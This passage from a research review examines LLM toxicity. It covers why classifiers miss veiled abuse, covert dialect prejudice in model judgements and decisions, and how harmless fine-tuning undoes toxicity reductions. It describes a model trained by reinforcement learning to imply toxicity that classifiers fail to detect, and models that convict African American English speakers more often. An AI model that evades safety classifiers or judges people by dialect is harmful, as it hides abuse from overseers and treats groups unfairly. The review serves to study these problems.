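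One possible way around the problem is to translate a model's output into English and score the translation. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Bell and colleagues (2025) found that this detects toxicity better than multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. But translation can soften an insult or lose a local meaning, so a low score may be due to the translation rather than the model. Native speakers who rate continuations from before and after tuning, without knowing which are which, would give more reliable evidence.

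## What tuning misses and what later training undoes

Even in English, where toxicity classifiers work best, a model with a low toxicity score can still produce harm that the score doesn't measure. Text can be hateful without containing a rude word, and a model can judge people by their dialect without writing anything a classifier would flag. A score also applies only to the version of the model that researchers tested, and many people train released models further.

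### Abuse without abusive words

Text can be toxic without containing a slur or swear word, as when a remark judges a woman's character by how much skin she covers. In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) tested whether classifiers catch such toxicity when a language model writes it. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for responses that implied something toxic and had three annotators label each one. The annotators judged 57% of the responses toxic. The Perspective classifier missed 97% of those, and the best of the five classifiers, an OpenAI language model acting as a judge, missed 58%.

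Perspective also did poorly on older datasets of veiled hate. It missed 14% of a collection of openly offensive tweets but 72% of the toxic statements from ToxiGen. It also flags harmless text that mentions minorities, so studies that use it to score responses to ToxiGen prompts may both miss toxic responses and count harmless ones as toxic.

Wen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make a 13-billion-parameter Llama model better at implying toxicity. Averaged over the five classifiers, the share of toxic responses that went undetected rose from 77% to 87%. It rose most, from 64% to 90%, for the one classifier whose score was part of the reward, but the others also missed more. The algorithm they used, PPO, can evidently make a model more or less toxic depending on the reward.

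In a variant of the experiment closer to ordinary detoxification, the researchers removed the reward for implied toxicity and kept only the penalty for text that the classifier recognised as toxic. The share of responses that people judged toxic fell from 54% to 21%, so training against a classifier did remove much of the veiled abuse. But the classifiers now missed 86% of the toxic responses that remained. A developer who checked only the classifiers would have overestimated the improvement, because the share of responses that a classifier would correctly flag fell by 77% on average, while the share that people judged toxic fell by 61%.

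Better training data restored much of the detection. Wen and colleagues trained a classifier on 4,000 labelled toxic responses from the two models and an existing set of conversations in which people had provoked chatbots. It caught 79% of the toxic responses from the reinforcement-learning model, while the same type of classifier trained only on the conversations caught 10%. A version trained without any examples from that model still caught 72%. However, the study reports only the share of toxic responses caught, and a classifier can raise that share by flagging more text overall, including harmless text.

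All of these models were instructed or trained to imply something toxic. The results show that classifiers can miss such text, but they do not measure how often an ordinary tuned assistant writes it.

### A replication on open and veiled hate

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, tested DExperts on both kinds of prompt. DExperts steers a model using two others, one fine-tuned on harmless comments and one on toxic comments, and leaves the steered model's weights unchanged, so the results are not direct evidence about instruction tuning or preference tuning.

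On its own, the smallest version of GPT-2 wrote toxic continuations for 4.2% of prompts from Gehman and colleagues' dataset. With DExperts, the rate was zero on those prompts but 1.5% on prompts from ToxiGen. Surana and colleagues call this difference a robustness gap and suggest that the DExperts model trained on toxic comments was given too few examples of veiled hate.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of it. The researchers did not run untreated GPT-2 on ToxiGen, so 1.5% could be a large reduction or none at all. The test also allowed completions of up to 30 tokens instead of 20. Perspective scored the completions, so the true rate of veiled hate could be much higher.

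The replication also measured how much steering slows generation. A continuation took about 0.2 seconds without DExperts and 2.0 seconds with it, because three models run instead of one. On ToxiGen, the average was 3.2 seconds. Surana and colleagues attribute the extra time to the difficulty of the prompts, but completions that were 50% longer would account for most of it.

### Prejudice against a dialect

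A model can also be prejudiced without producing any hateful text. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts a technique from sociolinguistics in which people judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. The researchers placed tweets in African American English and in standard American English into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be". One pair of tweets begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They then compared the probabilities that language models assigned to adjectives like "intelligent" or "lazy" as the next word.

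For 2,019 of the tweets, the researchers had a translation into the other dialect with the same meaning, so any difference in the models' responses must come from the dialect. They also used unrelated tweets from the two dialects, which is more realistic because people who speak differently often write about different things. These prompts never mentioned race. To measure overt prejudice, the researchers asked the same models directly about African Americans.

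In the 12 models tested, the covert associations were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that researchers have recorded among Americans since 1933. The overt associations were much more positive. Larger models showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which it trained with human feedback. Overt stereotypes were significantly weaker and more favourable in GPT-3.5, but covert stereotypes did not change significantly. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of covert stereotypes was −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5. Their strength rose from 0.153 to 0.187, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

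Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback training widens the gap between overt and covert prejudice. The gap widened because overt prejudice fell, while covert prejudice did not reliably grow. The comparison used only nine prompts and one pair of commercial models, which may differ in more than the feedback, so an effect on covert prejudice in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

The researchers attribute this to common feedback datasets, which contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Raters penalise insults they see, but a pair of responses doesn't show them that the model gives "lazy" a slightly higher probability after a particular verb form. Their ratings therefore provide little training signal to change that probability.

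The associations can still affect decisions. In hypothetical trials where a short text from the defendant was the only evidence, the models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants described as guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively. A toxicity classifier would not flag a verdict such as "convicted".

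### Dialect tests published in 2026

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested three tuned models released in 2024 on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model from the GPT-4 family. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. Tweets in standard English got higher ratings on positive traits and lower ratings on negative ones. The effect size was 0.59 to 0.69 for how articulate a tweet was, and below 0.2 for determination.

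The differences grew when a model rated both versions of a tweet side by side. In DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%. This matters for uses such as hiring, where a model may have to rank applicants. But some of the traits are hard to separate from spelling and formality. A low rating for sophistication may partly reflect casual writing, while rating someone as unintelligent is more clearly a judgement about the person.

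Naming the dialect in the prompt often made the bias worse, especially in side-by-side ratings. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier finding by Hofmann and colleagues that overt prejudice had declined. But Hofmann and colleagues asked about a racial group without showing the model any text, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect of a tweet that the model was rating. A model may have learned to describe African Americans favourably in general and still give a low rating to a text labelled as African American English.

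The researchers also tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to give each tweet in African American English the rating it had originally given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, this reduced the effect size for about half of the traits but increased it for others, including aggression and rudeness. The results were just as mixed when the model rated tweets side by side.

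Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models on 260 sentences in four varieties of English, with prompts about choosing a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate. Negative adjectives were about 17% more probable after African American English than after standard American English, and about 13% more probable after Nigerian Pidgin. They were about 15% less probable after standard Nigerian English, so the models don't penalise every non-American variety.

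These effects are small, with effect sizes of about 0.2 or less, and only modestly larger than those from trivial changes such as replacing "likes red" with "likes blue". Some of the shifts also don't indicate an opinion. For example, both "loud" and "quiet" became more probable descriptions of a roommate after text in Nigerian Pidgin. The agreement between models is more persuasive, since all ten leaned towards negative adjectives for a roommate who used African American English. However, the main results combine base and instruction-tuned models, so they don't show what tuning changed.

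Two other findings suggest how tuning could affect models' treatment of dialects. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models all preferred standard American continuations, even after text in African American English. Adjusting the models' internal activations shifted this preference more than fine-tuning a small adapter did. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites work by Mire and colleagues, who found that reward models often give lower scores to text in African American English and are on average 4% less accurate on it. If developers use such a reward model, preference tuning could add to the prejudice against the dialect.

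### Further training on harmless examples

Developers often fine-tune a released model for their own task. Hawkins and colleagues tested whether this affects toxicity even when the new training data is harmless. They used Dolly, a dataset from the software company Databricks with about 15,000 instructions and responses for tasks such as answering questions and summarising text. It contains no intentionally toxic content.

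The researchers took six models that Google, Meta and Microsoft had already tuned, then trained each one for a single pass through Dolly. They trained only an adapter, on one modest graphics card. The table gives the share of completions to all 2,400 prompts that their hate-speech classifier marked as toxic. Microsoft did not release base versions of its Phi models.

| Model | Base | Tuned by the developer | After Dolly |
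|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Toxicity rose in five of the six models. In Gemma-2-2B, the new training undid 90% of the reduction from Google's tuning, and in Llama-3.1-8B it undid 86% of the reduction from Meta's. Gemma-2B ended up more toxic than its base model. On the most severe prompts, its toxicity rate rose from 1.5% to 14.6%, compared with 8.7% for the base model.

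Llama-2-7B is the exception. Its rate fell by half a percentage point (the paper's text says 0.1), too little to count as a real change. Yet Hawkins and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which harmless training data weakened the safety training of models including Llama-2-7B. This fits the earlier sign that refusals and toxic continuations are partly independent.

Some of the increase could come from 4-bit storage, which saves memory by recording each weight less precisely. Five of the six Dolly-tuned models have a label for it in their names. The paper does not report scores for 4-bit versions without the Dolly training, so there is no way to separate the two effects in those five. The sixth model, Phi-3.5-mini, has no such label, but its toxicity also rose, from 3.9% to 6.4%.

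### Forgetting or learning something new

Hawkins and colleagues suggest two explanations for the increase but leave testing them to later work. Training on Dolly may undo the developers' earlier tuning, in which case each model should move back towards the rate of its own base model. Or the models may pick up new behaviour from Dolly, in which case different models should end up at similar rates.

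Their results allow a rough check of this explanation. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B returned almost to their base rates, as forgetting predicts. But simple forgetting can't explain the results for the other two models. Llama-2-7B had the highest base rate of the four and the lowest rate after Dolly, while Gemma-2B had the lowest base rate and the highest rate after Dolly.

The second explanation fits somewhat better. The six models had rates between 0.6% and 6.3% before the Dolly training and between 5.8% and 8.8% after it. The second explanation would also explain why Llama-2-7B barely changed, since it started close to the later range. But most of the base models fall in nearly the same range, so one dataset is not enough to tell the explanations apart. If researchers repeated the experiment with a very different harmless dataset, the models should reach a different final rate if learning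 is the cause, but return to their base rates again if forgetting is.

Supervised fine-tuning on clean text also raised toxicity in Neplenbroek and colleagues' models, perhaps because it made them behave less like assistants. That explanation is less convincing for Dolly, a dataset of instructions and responses.

### Models modified by other developers

Hawkins and colleagues also tested whether such changes occur in practice. For each of the same six models, they chose two popular modified versions that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. These 12 versions had more than 60,000 downloads in total in the previous month. The descriptions in the table come largely from the models' names, because the documentation was often incomplete.

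| Starting model | Modified version | Toxic completions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B chat | "Uncensored" | 6.3% → 10.0% |
| Llama-2-7B chat | Guanaco | 6.3% → 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | German | 4.1% → 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | Chinese | 4.1% → 5.5% |
| Gemma-2B IT | Customer support | 1.1% → 2.4% |
| Gemma-2B IT | SFT on preferred responses | 1.1% → 6.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B IT | Altered to refuse less | 0.6% → 0.8% |
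| Gemma-2-2B IT | EZO | 0.6% → 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | ORPO | 3.5% → 10.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | Alpaca-style classification | 3.5% → 3.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Italian | 3.9% → 4.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Japanese | 3.9% → 3.6% |

The purpose of a modification poorly predicted its effect on toxicity, both for the two models altered to refuse less and for models trained for a particular language. On the most severe prompts, the German version of Llama-3.1-8B was less toxic than Meta's model (5.7% against 7.2%), while the Chinese version was more toxic (10.2%). Both differences were statistically credible.

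Users had little other information about the models. None of the uploaders published safety test results, and Hawkins and colleagues could not see exactly which data or training methods the uploaders had used. The researchers advise developers to test a model for toxicity before and after fine-tuning it, and users to run their own tests if the developer hasn't published any.

Most of the modified models kept at least part of the original reduction. Of the eight whose base models are public, only the uncensored Llama and the Gemma version trained on preferred responses were more toxic than their base models. Both versions of Gemma-2-2B stayed below 1%, even though training on Dolly raised the same model to 6.0%. Whether Gemma-2-2B kept its reduction therefore depended on what it was trained on next.

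### Whether the tuning method affects durability

We can't tell from these experiments whether a reduction in toxicity from DPO or PPO lasts longer than one from supervised fine-tuning, because each company used its own mixture of methods and data, and Hawkins and colleagues started from the finished models. Gemma's reduction was less durable than Llama 2's in the Dolly test, but the two models also differ in size, pretraining and starting toxicity rate.

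The work on network internals found that DPO left GPT-2's toxic value vectors almost unchanged, which is one reason to expect its reductions in toxicity to be reversible. Researchers have not examined other methods in the same way, so this finding isn't evidence that those methods are more durable. Hawkins and colleagues didn't examine their models' internals, so they can't tell whether training on Dolly reactivated suppressed neurons or changed something else.

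A direct test would tune copies of one base model, each with a different method, until all were equally toxic, and then train every copy on Dolly with the same settings. Matching the starting toxicity matters because a model at 0.6% has much more room to get worse than one at 6.3%.

The choice of later training method doesn't offer clear protection either. Among the models that other developers modified, the two with the largest increases were, judging by their names, trained with different methods: one with ORPO, a preference-tuning method, and the other with supervised fine-tuning. Hawkins and colleagues cite research showing that adapters cause less forgetting than training all the weights, but adapters are not a sufficient safeguard. Developers could mix pairs about toxicity into the new training data or penalise drift from the tuned model, but the Dolly experiment included neither.
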